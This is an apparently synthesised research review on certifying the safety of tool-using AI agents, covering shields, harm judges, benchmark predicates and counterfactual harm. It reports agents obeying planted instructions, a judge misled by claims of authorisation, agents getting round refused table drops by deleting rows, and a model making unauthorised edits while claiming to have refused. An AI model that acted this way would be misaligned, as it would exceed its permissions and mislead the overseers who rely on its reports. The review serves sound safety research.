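Histories can sometimes be merged without losing information needed to forecast harm, even when the Markov assumption fails. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs (2014)* shows, roughly, that one can merge histories and treat the result as a Markov model if the values of actions and the policy depend only on the merged state. Suppose two histories share an abstract state, but the agent is likely to open a report after one and an invoice after the other, and the next abstract state records which file it opened. The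 next state then depends on history, but if both files carry the same risk, merging the histories doesn't make a forecast of harm less accurate. The Markov assumption is therefore stricter than a forecast of risk requires. However, it is easier to test than whether merged histories carry equal risk, because it can be tested with logged transitions alone, while equal risk is close to what the designer wanted to establish.

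### The zero comes from the candidate successors

The simple term $T\eta/2$ also overstates how much merging histories weakens the certificate in the sandbox. Baheri and Wei derive it from a sharper bound, in which the program widens every confidence set by $\eta$ and repeats the worst-case calculation. The widened sets still contain only distributions over the candidate successors. If no sequence of permitted calls can reach the unsafe set through those candidates, widening the sets adds no probability of harm, and the certificate stays at zero for every $\eta$.

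The zero in the sandbox is probably of this kind. If the shield had permitted a call that could lead directly to harm and that the logs don't cover, the program would have had to assume that the call always leads to harm. Even if the logs covered such a call well, it would have added a few percentage points of risk to the result.

A certificate of exactly zero risk therefore depends very little on the logged frequencies. One could reach the same result by drawing an arrow from each state to its candidate successors and checking whether any path of permitted calls ends in harm. This is the logical kind of proof, with the candidate sets as the transition model. The frequencies matter only when the budget allows some risk.

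So the result depends on the candidate sets being complete. Baheri and Wei call the sets a "mild" assumption because they describe only which results a tool call can return, not how often it returns each one. The assumption is mild for a sandbox they built themselves, but a folder on a real file system may contain a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to a file somewhere else. If the link points to a production file, a write that looks local changes production. An engineer who didn't know about the link would list only safe successors for that call, and the certificate would stay at zero while the agent did damage.

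Each candidate set must also include every outcome that could follow any history. Suppose `send` is harmless until the user has opened a confidential attachment in the same session, and no predicate records whether that has happened. A candidate set compiled from sessions without attachments would omit the harmful outcome. The theorem on history dependence doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the candidate sets are complete.

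This is better than having no certificate. Listing what a call can do is usually easier than estimating how often it does each thing, and a colleague can review the list. Without such knowledge, the count-based shield had to forbid 80.2% of state-action pairs to be safe.

### Testing for memory in the logs

The certificate depends on the Markov assumption, so Baheri and Wei test that assumption on their logs. For each state and action with enough data, they check whether the distribution of the next state varies with the previous state. If it varies by more than chance would explain, the previous state contains information about the next state that the current one lacks. The procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

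On the grid, none of 160 testable pairs showed dependence, and in the sandbox none of 15 did. The researchers then deleted the confirmation predicate and repeated the sandbox test. This time the test rejected the Markov assumption for 4 of 7 pairs, and the largest difference rose to 0.18, just above the noise level of 0.16. The test can therefore catch a real defect, which matters because without this predicate the state no longer separates authorised changes from unauthorised ones.

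Looking further back makes the test weaker because each extra piece of history splits the same logs into smaller groups. When combinations of the previous state and previous action were compared, the largest difference in the defective sandbox rose to 0.63, against a noise level of 0.37, but the test rejected the null hypothesis for only 2 of 7 pairs. On the grid, no pair had enough data to test.

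Some defects can't be detected by comparing previous abstract states. Ray uses the example of an email assistant that must send nothing after the user revokes its access. Suppose the user gives confirmation, revokes it a few calls later, and the assistant keeps reading files. If the predicate "has confirmation" stays true after the revocation, then by the time the assistant sends a message, both the current and the previous abstract state are the same as in a run without a revocation.

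The test also covers only pairs that occur in the logs. In the sandbox, the scripted agent never took a dangerous route, so the calls that complete those routes are the ones with no data. Even a perfect result would not reveal harms that no predicate records. The file agent's variable $r$ stays at 0 after every history as long as the agent remains in its folder, so $r$ is perfectly Markov even in the runs where payroll loses a file.

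A Markov chain can evidently reproduce the lengths of runs while misrepresenting how the next state depends on earlier ones, so whether the error is detected depends on the test. *Measuring the Unmeasurable (2026)*, which fits Markov chains to agent logs, generated 15 datasets from an artificial process whose next step depends on the last two states. A test comparing the lengths of successful runs in the data and in the fitted chain rejected the chain for none of the datasets. A test comparing a model that uses only the last state with one that uses the last two rejected the chain for all 15.

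The paper's tests based on agent benchmarks are weaker evidence. Chains built from public summaries of seven agent frameworks passed both checks, but the paper sampled the test data from those same chains. It acknowledges that this shows internal consistency, not that real agent runs are Markov, and leaves raw runs from SWE-bench and $\tau$-bench to future work.

Baheri and Wei conclude that the test can refute a predicate set but never certify one. If the test fails, the designer needs to add a predicate. However, the guarantee assumes that the designer chose the abstraction before looking at the data, and adding a predicate in response to a failed test violates that assumption. Baheri and Wei therefore advise keeping the logs used to develop predicates separate from those used for certification.

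### When no action is safe in both situations

So far, merging histories has made forecasts less accurate. It can also leave a shield without any safe choice, as Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, prove. A harness is the software that stands between an LLM and its tools. It receives the model's proposal $a$ and picks an intervention, such as accepting, delaying or redirecting the call. Let $S(x, a)$ be the set of interventions that are certain to be safe in situation $x$. If the harness can't distinguish the situations in a group $G$, it needs one intervention that is safe in all of them:

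$$\bigcap_{x \in G} S(x,a) \neq \varnothing$$

A harness that acts only on the current observation and proposal can guarantee safety if and only if this holds for every group it might face.

Suppose a nearly full disk holds two versions of a large project, A and B, and neither is backed up. In some runs a colleague edited A last, and in others the colleague edited B last. The abstract state records only that two versions exist and that the disk is nearly full. The agent proposes to free space, and the harness can delete A, delete B or halt.

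| Intervention | A is the current version | B is the current version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | Loses the latest work | Safe |
| Delete B | Safe | Loses the latest work |
| Halt, with a day's space left | Safe | Safe |
| Halt, with the disk full in ten minutes | Customer orders are lost | Customer orders are lost |

With a day's space left, the safe sets are {delete B, halt} and {delete A, halt}. Their only common member is "halt", so the harness can stay safe only by leaving the job undone. If the disk will be full in ten minutes, halting is harmful too, and the safe sets are {delete B} and {delete A}. These have no common member, so no action is safe for the merged state even though each situation has a safe action. If both situations are equally likely, deleting either version destroys the latest work half the time.

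Baheri and Wei exclude the empty case by assuming that HALT is always safe. The assumption is reasonable for their file-system task, where an unfinished change does no harm, but an operator whose agent runs tasks with deadlines would have to check it.

The designer can repair the example by adding the predicate "A is the current version", which splits the merged state into two states with one safe deletion each. Alternatively, the designer can add a new intervention to the harness, such as moving one version to another disk, which is safe whichever version is current. The new intervention is often better because it works even if the record of who edited what is wrong.

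Three situations can have no safe action in common even if each pair does, as with the safe sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. A designer who tests each new situation against every existing one separately could miss this conflict.

Zhong and Zhu built a controlled test in which a model proposed updates and the harness had to send each one to whichever of two servers was in charge. In 428 of 450 episodes, all the model's proposals were valid. With full information, the harness completed all 428 without a violation. When it had no information about which server was in charge, it completed none. This result follows from the design, because withholding the update was the only action that was safe in both cases, and they had programmed the harness to do that. When they forced it to pick a server in a balanced pair of cases, it was wrong in one of the two. The experiment confirms that the conflict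 between safety and completing the task arises in working software, but Zhong and Zhu note that it doesn't directly test their theorem about merged histories.

That theorem concerns cautious merging, in which the merged model keeps every proposal and result that any of the histories allowed. This never makes an unsafe state look safe, but it may make safe states impossible to certify. In the paper's smallest example, an agent with one history makes only a harmless proposal, and an agent with another history makes only a proposal that would be fatal in the first agent's position. Once the two histories share a state, the model must include the fatal proposal in the first agent's position too, and it can no longer be used to certify anything.

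Whether to keep the histories apart in such a case depends on how much one trusts the claim that an agent with a given history will never make a given proposal. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the sandbox is a reason to doubt such claims. It was harmless in every ordinary episode but followed most of the hidden instructions when attacked. A certificate that relied on its ordinary behavior would have failed, which is a good argument for bounds that cover every controller, even though they forbid more.

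Keeping more history also takes more computation. An agent's software may have an LLM summarize an old transcript. Zhong and Zhu point out that a guarantee can rest on such a summary only if the summary preserves every distinction that affects future proposals, available interventions, observations and safe outcomes. An exact method instead tracks the set of all situations consistent with the record so far. With 20 possible situations, it may have to check up to 1,048,575 such sets, and with 40, up to about 1.1 trillion.

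## Harms that the recorded variables do not show

The tests of ProbGuard and of Baheri and Wei's shield scored harm with each method's own predicates, so they could not detect harm that those predicates missed. Measuring missed harm requires examining the world in another way and comparing the results. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) did this for 127 harmful runs in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*.

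### One judge, two sources of evidence

An agent that causes harm may leave evidence in its trajectory, in the files and settings it changed, or in both. Setia and colleagues gave one LLM a fixed definition of harm and varied only what it could see. As a trajectory judge, it read the task, the tool calls and the agent's final message. As an environment judge, it couldn't see the calls or the message, but it had read-only tools for inspecting the environment. As a combined judge, it had both sources.

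The researchers used three sets of runs. In the first, an agent with command-line access to a file system stole files, logged keystrokes or damaged documents. In the second, an agent in a web browser stole passwords and card details or tampered with the user's saved data. Both sets come from DecodingTrust-Arena, a collection of attack tasks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes the project it belongs to, which includes 50 simulated environments. The third set, OS-Harm, is 150 recorded sessions of an agent operating a desktop computer. For these sessions, the environment judge examined recorded screens and the original files because the live machine no longer existed.

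To establish which runs were harmful, the researchers used a separate check with administrator access for the file system and browser. The check did not use any of the judges' verdicts. For OS-Harm, they relied on human annotators, who had labelled each session from its trajectory.

| Source that revealed the harm | File system | Browser | OS-Harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 28 | 5 | 33 | 66 |
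| Environment judge only | 11 | 16 | 6 | 33 |
| Trajectory judge only | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| Harmful runs | 44 | 22 | 61 | 127 |

The trajectory judge found 60% of the harms and the environment judge found 78%. Together they found 86%. These percentages depend on the mix of runs. In the browser, the trajectory judge found only 5 of 22 harms, probably in part because it is harder to tell what a mouse click does than what a typed command does. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge did slightly better than the environment judge.

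Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge found were OS-Harm sessions in which the agent went along with a harmful instruction but made no changes to the computer. It is debatable whether this counts as real-world harm, but an operator would want to know about it. One of the other two harms has a doubtful label. The agent had supposedly redirected web addresses to a malicious server, but the evidence suggests that the redirects were there before it started.

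The extra coverage also brings more false alarms. On the 86 harmless OS-Harm sessions, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms and the environment judge 14, and at least one of them raised an alarm in 15 sessions. Some of these alarms may be correct, because annotators who worked from trajectories could have missed harm that was visible only in the environment. The other two sets provide little evidence about false alarms, because the file-system set contains a single harmless run and the environment judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless browser runs.

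When harm is rare, a false-alarm rate of 17% means that most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are harmful. At the OS-Harm rates, the two judges together would flag about 77 of those and about 1,730 harmless ones, so about 4% of the alarms would be real. Setia and colleagues suggest running the environment judge once over a set of test tasks to find harms that the existing checks miss, and then writing cheap checks for those harms. They don't propose it for continuous monitoring, partly because of its cost.

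### Two judges or one with everything

The combined judge, which sees all the evidence, found 102 of the 127 harms, while the two separate judges found 109. Most of the gap comes from OS-Harm, where the combined judge found 42 harms and the separate judges found 47. In the file system and the browser, the gap was only one or two runs.

On the OS-Harm sessions, the combined judge made 7.4 calls per session to gather evidence, while the environment judge made 18.5. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge with an account of events stops investigating. They may be right, but the trajectory also answers some questions that the environment judge needs tools to answer. Their abstract also includes the claim that the combined judge misses more harm than the environment judge. In the detailed counts, the combined judge missed less overall, since the environment judge found only 99.

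Using two judges also gives two chances to detect a harm. Setia and colleagues ran each judge once, so part of the gain from separate judges may come from the extra run. A fair control would have run the combined judge twice and counted a harm if either run found it.

A better reason to keep them apart is that whoever writes the prompt can influence what the trajectory judge reads. In one experiment an agent copied private files with the same command under several sets of instructions. With only a request to confirm that the operation had completed, the trajectory judge recognised the harm in 4 of 6 runs. With an added claim that a lead security engineer had authorised the work, it did so in 1 of 6. The environment judge recognised the harm in all 6 runs both times. With so few runs the drop could be chance ($p = 0.24$). But in 27 of its 31 misses in the file system and browser, the trajectory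 judge's reasons mentioned authorisation, instructions or routine work. An abstraction map that takes facts such as "the user approved this" from a transcript could be misled in the same way.

### A check for one route to the harm

Benchmarks usually score harm with predicates written before any agent runs the task. For a stolen file, the predicate might be "a copy of `access.log` exists in `/tmp/stolen_user_data`". If this is true, the agent has probably stolen the file. But the labelling condition requires the predicate to be true whenever the agent has stolen the file, and the predicate is false if the agent put the copy in another folder instead.

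Setia and colleagues kept the harm fixed and changed how the agent was to cause it. These are the main results for the file system.

| Route | Runs | Correct: prewritten predicate | Correct: trajectory judge | Correct: environment judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the benchmark's authors expected | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Different destination folder | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Encoded file contents | 7 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
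| Different mechanism | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Different file name | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Across all routes, the predicates caught 8 of 44 file-system harms. They caught 15 of 22 browser harms and missed only the 7 that did not follow the expected route. In one of those 7, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy.

The test shows how small a change is enough to stop a predicate from matching. These figures don't estimate how often predicates fail in ordinary use. The researchers designed most of the variants to prevent a match, and an agent left to itself might take the expected route nearly every time.

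Agents also switch to a different method without any researcher asking them to. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small open-weight models 9,468 times across nine database systems and compared the database before and after each run. In one task, a support note contained a planted instruction to delete all cancelled orders. The scoring program counted an agent as obeying if orders disappeared. Of the 18 agents that saw the note on the search database OpenSearch, the program counted 3 as obeying. Another 8 had marked the orders as deleted without removing them, and including those would bring the total to 11.

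A shield can have the same weakness. Kaya and colleagues gave some agents accounts without permission to drop a table or empty it in one command. In a task about freeing disk space, some agents responded to a refused command by deleting rows from the same table. This happened in 6 of 36 runs on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. A proof that the agent never drops a table would have been correct in all 14 runs.

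Across all the main tasks on PostgreSQL, agents permanently destroyed original records in 21 of 432 runs with full permissions and 21 of 432 with restricted permissions. About half of the 21 losses with full permissions came from the planted instruction, which the agents could carry out with ordinary row deletions. The restrictions mainly protected a backup table. They worked much better on Valkey, another database system, where nearly all losses came from commands that wipe a whole database. Forbidding those commands cut the number of runs that lost original records from 48 to zero.

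A predicate that names one route to a harm can be adequate if almost all the harm comes by that route and there are few others. Otherwise it is safer to name the result, for example "every order that existed before the run still exists unchanged, unless the task permits the change". This predicate covers orders that are dropped, deleted or marked as deleted. Setia and colleagues acknowledge that their variants would not defeat a general comparison of all files, which would detect a stolen copy in any folder it covers.

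### Changes that no variable records

Even a check of results covers only the results its author chose. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, compared complete copies of a simulated company database taken before and after each run. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop until an advisory board approved a change to a computer system. The benchmark's own checks tested whether a related incident had reopened and whether the change still had the status "implement".

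Agents made unauthorised edits in 58 runs, but the benchmark checked only the status column. It marked all 37 runs in which the agent altered the status as failures. It marked the other 21 as successes, although the agent had altered something else, such as the description or the implementation plan.

The transcript would not always have revealed the harm. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change while saying it had refused the task. A predicate such as "the agent refused", computed from its message, would have been wrong in all 12. This behavior was mostly limited to that model.

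A single clean test gives little reassurance, even when the check covers everything. Claude Opus 4.6 made unauthorised edits in 5 of 32 runs of this task. At that rate, a single run has an 84% chance of showing no damage, and an auditor needs about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%. Setia and colleagues ran each file-system and browser variant once, so the same caution applies to their results.

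Some designers track a sample instead of every record. Kaya and colleagues placed a legal-hold mark on one row in fifty and used the permanent loss of marked rows as their main measure of damage. One task asked the agent to repair a nightly revenue report, which failed because five orders had negative totals. In 19 of 612 runs the agent deleted production orders, none of them marked. This is unsurprising, because if the marks have nothing to do with which rows an agent deletes, five deletions miss every marked row with probability

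$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

Sampling works well for detecting large losses, since 200 such deletions would miss every marked row only about 2% of the time. It works badly for small losses, even though deleting the wrong five orders can matter a great deal. Kaya and colleagues later added a broader measure, which found damage in 698 runs over the main set of tasks. Of those runs, 612 involved marked rows.

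The marks could also overstate the damage. In 215 of the 392 runs with permanent loss and full permissions, the agent destroyed only rows in a backup copy. In 154 of those 215, the user had asked it to remove everything except the tables on a list, which did not include the backup.

One way around the problem is to list what the agent may change and count every other change as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Across 2,211 runs by eleven models, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as "forward Alice's email" when two emails fit. When those requests are excluded, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change.

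This method does not require anyone to foresee a particular harm, but it measures only whether an agent's actions were permitted. It counts an unrequested comment on an internal ticket as a violation even if the comment helps a colleague, and it records no violation when an agent deletes payroll files from its permitted folder.

The high rates partly reflect tasks built around traps. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) looked for the same problem in ordinary business tasks, where the checks only tested whether the requested result existed. An audit of the agents' requests found duplicate records on 2 of 200 tasks for a command-line agent and on none for an agent with ready-made tools. Other unrequested changes were also rare. So checks that ignore unrequested changes may still miss little harm.

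Comparing the database before and after also misses harms that depend on how two facts relate. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies and medication interactions, that can be noticed only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own. Suppose an agent orders the meal its user chose, which contains nuts, and an old email mentions that one guest is allergic to them. The order is authorised and the database records it correctly. To label this state unsafe, the designer needs a variable for "the meal contains something a guest can't eat" and a way to compute it from data in two separate applications.

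### Effects that come after the check

An inspection of the environment can miss harm that has not happened yet. In one run by Setia and colleagues, the agent set up a keystroke-logging program that had not yet taken effect when the environment judge inspected the machine. They argue that examining the world at one moment cannot settle such a case. The combined judge, which also had the trajectory, did find this harm because that record showed the agent setting up the program.

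*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a simple formal description of delay. Let $x_t$ be the observable state at step $t$, $a_t$ the agent's action and $D$ the delay. The harm signal is

$$\tilde c_t = \begin{cases} g(x_{t-D:t},\, a_{t-D:t}) & \text{if } t \ge D \\ 0 & \text{if } t < D \end{cases}$$

where $g$ computes the signal from the states and actions of the last $D$ steps. If a step is one day and $D$ is 25, the signal stays at 0 for the first 25 days whatever the agent does. The payroll files are an example. An agent may delete one of them on the 3rd of the month, in a job that ends within the hour, and nobody loses anything until payroll runs on the 28th. Any measure of realised harm at the end of the job gives 0.

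A designer can catch delayed harm by waiting longer before checking or by recording its causes. Kaya and colleagues did the second by including settings in their comparison. In one run, an agent meant to free disk space set the messaging system Kafka to keep its production audit log for four days instead of seven. Kafka deletes the older entries at its next routine check, by default within five minutes. Until then, every entry would still be in place, but the changed setting would already be visible.

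Recording the causes of damage also produces false alarms. The scoring program flagged six runs as leaving delayed damage, but when the researchers read them, they found it only in the run described above. In one of the other five, the agent had set a memory limit far above the size of the data, so the database never had to remove anything.

Waiting doesn't reveal a harm that never enters the record. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) considers agents that run a business. If an agent lets the shelves run empty, the sales log doesn't register customers who left with nothing, so demand appears lower than it was. A regular customer who receives too little may order less weeks later. That reduction appears in the log, but by then many other decisions could explain it. A variable for "shelf empty" would record the problem on the first day.

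### Effects outside the inspected system

A before-and-after comparison covers only the state that was recorded. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on old Windows programs, takes snapshots only of "benchmark-relevant state". This is a sensible way to keep the test manageable, but it leaves out changes elsewhere on the machine.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 reports of incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 42% of them, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, the user's other files or secrets such as passwords. Comparing only the project folder before and after would miss some or all of the damage in these cases. People are more likely to report dramatic accidents, so the share among all accidents may be lower.

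Inspecting the whole machine would reveal most of those changes, but not what happens after information leaves it. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 169 of the 337 runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible outside the workspace, such as an email to an external recipient. The benchmark records that the agent sent the email, but not whether the recipient ignored, forwarded or acted on it.

Test environments tend to leave out the later consequences of an agent's actions. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, replaces the internet with simulated services so that a test can't leak real data. The paper acknowledges that this limits how well it can measure effects further along the network. For example, a simulated server can record that it received a password, but no stranger will then use that password to log in.

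When harm happens outside the system's boundary, a designer can label only the last event inside it. For example, the designer could count every message to an external address as unsafe unless a person has approved it. This rule covers harm that nobody could inspect afterwards, but it also stops the agent from answering an ordinary customer until someone approves the reply.

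## Harm as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

In two runs of the same clean-up job, a file called `budget.xlsx` is missing at the end. In the first run, the agent deleted it. In the second, a colleague had already removed it that morning. The folder's final contents are identical, so any predicate on those contents has the same value for both runs. If the missing file counts as unsafe, the second agent is blamed for a colleague's decision, and if it doesn't, the first agent's deletion counts as safe.

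This happens in practice, as with the malicious redirects in the tests by Setia and colleagues that were probably there before the agent started.

### What a record of the past can repair

The usual remedy is a history variable, an extra part of the state that records a past event, such as "the agent has deleted `budget.xlsx`". With this variable, the two runs end in different states, so the designer can label only the first one unsafe. But a history variable doesn't work in every case.

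| What happened | File at the end | Did the agent delete it? | File in the comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted it | Gone | Yes | Present, if the agent had left it alone |
| A colleague had already deleted it | Gone | No | Gone, whatever the agent did |
| The agent deleted it at 1:59, and a scheduled program would have done so at 2:00 | Gone | Yes | Gone, if the agent had left it alone |
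| The agent failed to renew the storage contract, and the provider deleted it | Gone | No | Present, if the agent had renewed |

The history variable distinguishes the first row from the second, but not the first from the third, where the file was about to disappear anyway, or the second from the fourth, where the agent caused the loss by doing nothing. A designer could add a variable for the missed renewal, but it would record only that the agent missed it, not whether renewing would have saved the file, which depends on what the provider would have done.

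Some requirements can be checked without knowing what would otherwise have happened. "The agent never deletes a file that has no backup" concerns the agent's conduct, so an accurate log is enough to check it. Checking "Nobody is worse off because of the agent" requires comparing the actual run with one that never took place.

### A default action and two treatments

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formula for this comparison. They start from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague, so they compare the action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$ that the user of the formula has to choose. Let $x$ be the circumstances, $y$ the outcome, and $U$ a number for how well off the person is. For outcomes that one can list, the harm is

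$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default action would have produced for the same person on the same occasion. Taking the maximum with 0 counts only the cases where that outcome would have been better than the actual one, so a possible benefit can't cancel a possible harm.

Computing the probability requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and hidden factors. One uses the actual outcome to work out which hidden factors are likely, replaces the action with the default, and recalculates the outcome.

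Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. The model has three independent hidden factors: 50% of patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient on treatment 2 dies only if she is allergic, which also has probability 0.2. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the chance that a patient would have survived untreated but dies on the treatment. For treatment 1 this is zero, because everyone who dies on it would have died anyway. For treatment 2 it is the chance of being both robust and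 allergic, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who survive but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

Subtracting the last row from the one above gives 30 points for both treatments, which is the gain over the 50% who survive untreated. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected gain over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that only maximises expected utility may therefore add any amount of harm in return for an equal amount of benefit. To change this, they subtract $\lambda$ times the harm from the utility. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, they could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

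The 10% in the table depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. A trial can measure that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on treatment 2, but no patient can be both treated and untreated. The trial results are therefore consistent with any harm from zero, if no allergic patient is robust, to 20%, if all of them are. Richens and colleagues say that their definition requires knowledge of the causal model, and they discuss upper bounds on harm for when the model is unknown.

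Logs of an agent's work have the same limit. Suppose an agent restarts servers that have stopped responding. Its logs may show how often servers recover with and without a restart, but not whether a particular server that failed after a restart would have recovered without one.

### Why no score for outcomes is enough

The paper's main theorem concerns what Richens and colleagues call factual objectives, which depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. These include expected utility and any table of costs for actions and results, so a step cost like the one in TAS and a large penalty for entering an unsafe set are both factual objectives.

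An action is strictly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem covers single decisions with a default action and at least two others. It assumes that the person's preferences depend to some extent on outcomes, so that for any two of these actions, the best result of one is better than the worst result of the other. Under these conditions, for every factual objective, there is some change in the environment after which maximising that objective can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the designer retrains the agent.

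For example, suppose a designer penalizes deaths after treatment 2 more heavily, so the agent prescribes treatment 1. New formulations then swap the two drugs' properties, so that treatment 1 kills allergic patients and treatment 2 is harmless. Both survival rates are still 80%. Because the agent's data look the same, it keeps prescribing treatment 1, which now kills 10% of patients who would have survived untreated.

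If doctors could test for robustness, the data would show that all robust patients survive on the harmless drug and only 80% on the other, and an ordinary objective would lead to the right choice. The variable "used elsewhere" had a similar effect for the 200-file agent. But the theorem also applies to the larger set of variables, since some other change could alter a factor that the set still omits. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is or how much harm would follow, so it gives no reason to expect a particular scoring rule to fail soon.

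Penalising risk cannot replace penalising harm. In another example from the same paper, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. Suppose the assistant scores each option as the expected return minus 0.004 times the variance. The trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, cancelling scores 80, and multiplying the investment scores at most 62.5. The assistant cancels, which costs Alice $20 on average, because its score penalises it for market swings it did not cause. An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone never cancels it.

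### Pre-emption and the choice of default

In the third row of the first table, the agent deletes the file one minute before a scheduled program would have done so. The formula above assigns this no harm because the file would have been gone at 2:00 either way, even though the agent did destroy it. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a definition that counts this deletion as harm. It uses a default utility $d$, the level of well-being that the person could expect, in place of a default action. Taking action $x$ harms a person if there are an outcome $o$, a better outcome $o'$ and an alternative action $x'$ such that

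$$u(o)<d \quad\text{and}\quad x \text{ rather than } x' \text{ caused } o \text{ rather than } o', \text{ with } u(o)<u(o')$$

The word "caused" has a technical meaning here. To test whether an action caused an outcome, we change the action and may hold some other variables at their actual values. In the file example, the scheduled program did not delete the file, because the agent had already done so. If we hold the program's inaction fixed and suppose that the agent left the file alone, the file survives. The agent's deletion therefore caused the loss, and it harmed the owner if the owner could expect to have the file.

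Beckers and colleagues add a third condition for strict harm: the actual outcome must be no better than what would have followed from the alternative with nothing held fixed. In their example, Bob is the driver of an autonomous car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring him. He would have been injured more seriously if the car had done nothing. If these are the only two options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The dispute is therefore about which actions were available to the car, and the definition doesn't settle it.

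Richens and colleagues can also count the early deletion as harm by using a second version of their measure, which follows only some causal paths. Here it would ignore the effect of the agent's deletion on the scheduled program. Beckers and colleagues object that no rule determines which paths to ignore, so a modeller can adjust the choice until the answer looks right.

The reply is that some cases need different treatment even though their causal equations are the same. In one case, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a second thief from taking $2. In another, somebody shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Most people would say the first thief harmed Bob, but many would hesitate to say the shooter did. A formula that uses only the equations and utilities must treat the two cases alike.

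Richens and colleagues also offer a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning. If his officer tries to rescue him, one enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier, and if the officer doesn't try, a second one will. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Under the rival definition, we can hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. If the officer had then attempted a rescue, neither sharpshooter would have fired and the soldier would have lived. By this definition, the officer harmed the soldier, even though no choice open to the officer would have saved him.

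For an agent, the better version of the comparison depends on its purpose. An investigation into who destroyed a file should count the early deletion. A shield that permits or blocks the deletion could reasonably use the total effect, which is nil if the scheduled program would have run. But if someone had switched that program off the day before, the total effect is the loss of the file, so a cautious designer may prefer to use the direct effect for the shield as well.

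The choice of default is also disputed. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, severe reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula compares the prescription with itself and yields no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is a baseline for comparison and need not be the morally preferred action, so to determine whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare it with no drug.

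Expectations also affect whether an outcome counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues contrast a waiter who gets no tip in the United States, where tips are part of his income, with one in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure is the same, but only the first waiter ends up worse off than his default. Similarly, the agent that fails to renew the storage contract does harm if the default is carrying out its instructions, but not if the default is doing nothing.

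Both papers treat this flexibility as an advantage. It can be a problem in a safety guarantee, because a developer could choose a lenient default. For example, if the default is what the previous version of the agent would have done, any harm that version would also have caused counts as zero. Developers therefore have to state the default when they make claims about expected harm, just as they have to state the labels when they make claims about unsafe states.

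### Penalising change in general

Both definitions need someone to say how well off each person is. Work on impact measures tries to avoid this by penalising change in general, without a list of harms. It began with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the adjusted reward as

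$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A task that requires some destruction, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, remains possible if its reward is high enough.

Their deviation measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

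$$d(c;c')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\max\{0,\;R(c';z)-R(c;z)\}$$

Here $c$ is the actual state, $c'$ is the baseline state, $n$ is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state $z$. In the simplest version, $R(x;y)$ is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach $y$ from $x$. A discounted version also accounts for how long the agent takes to get there.

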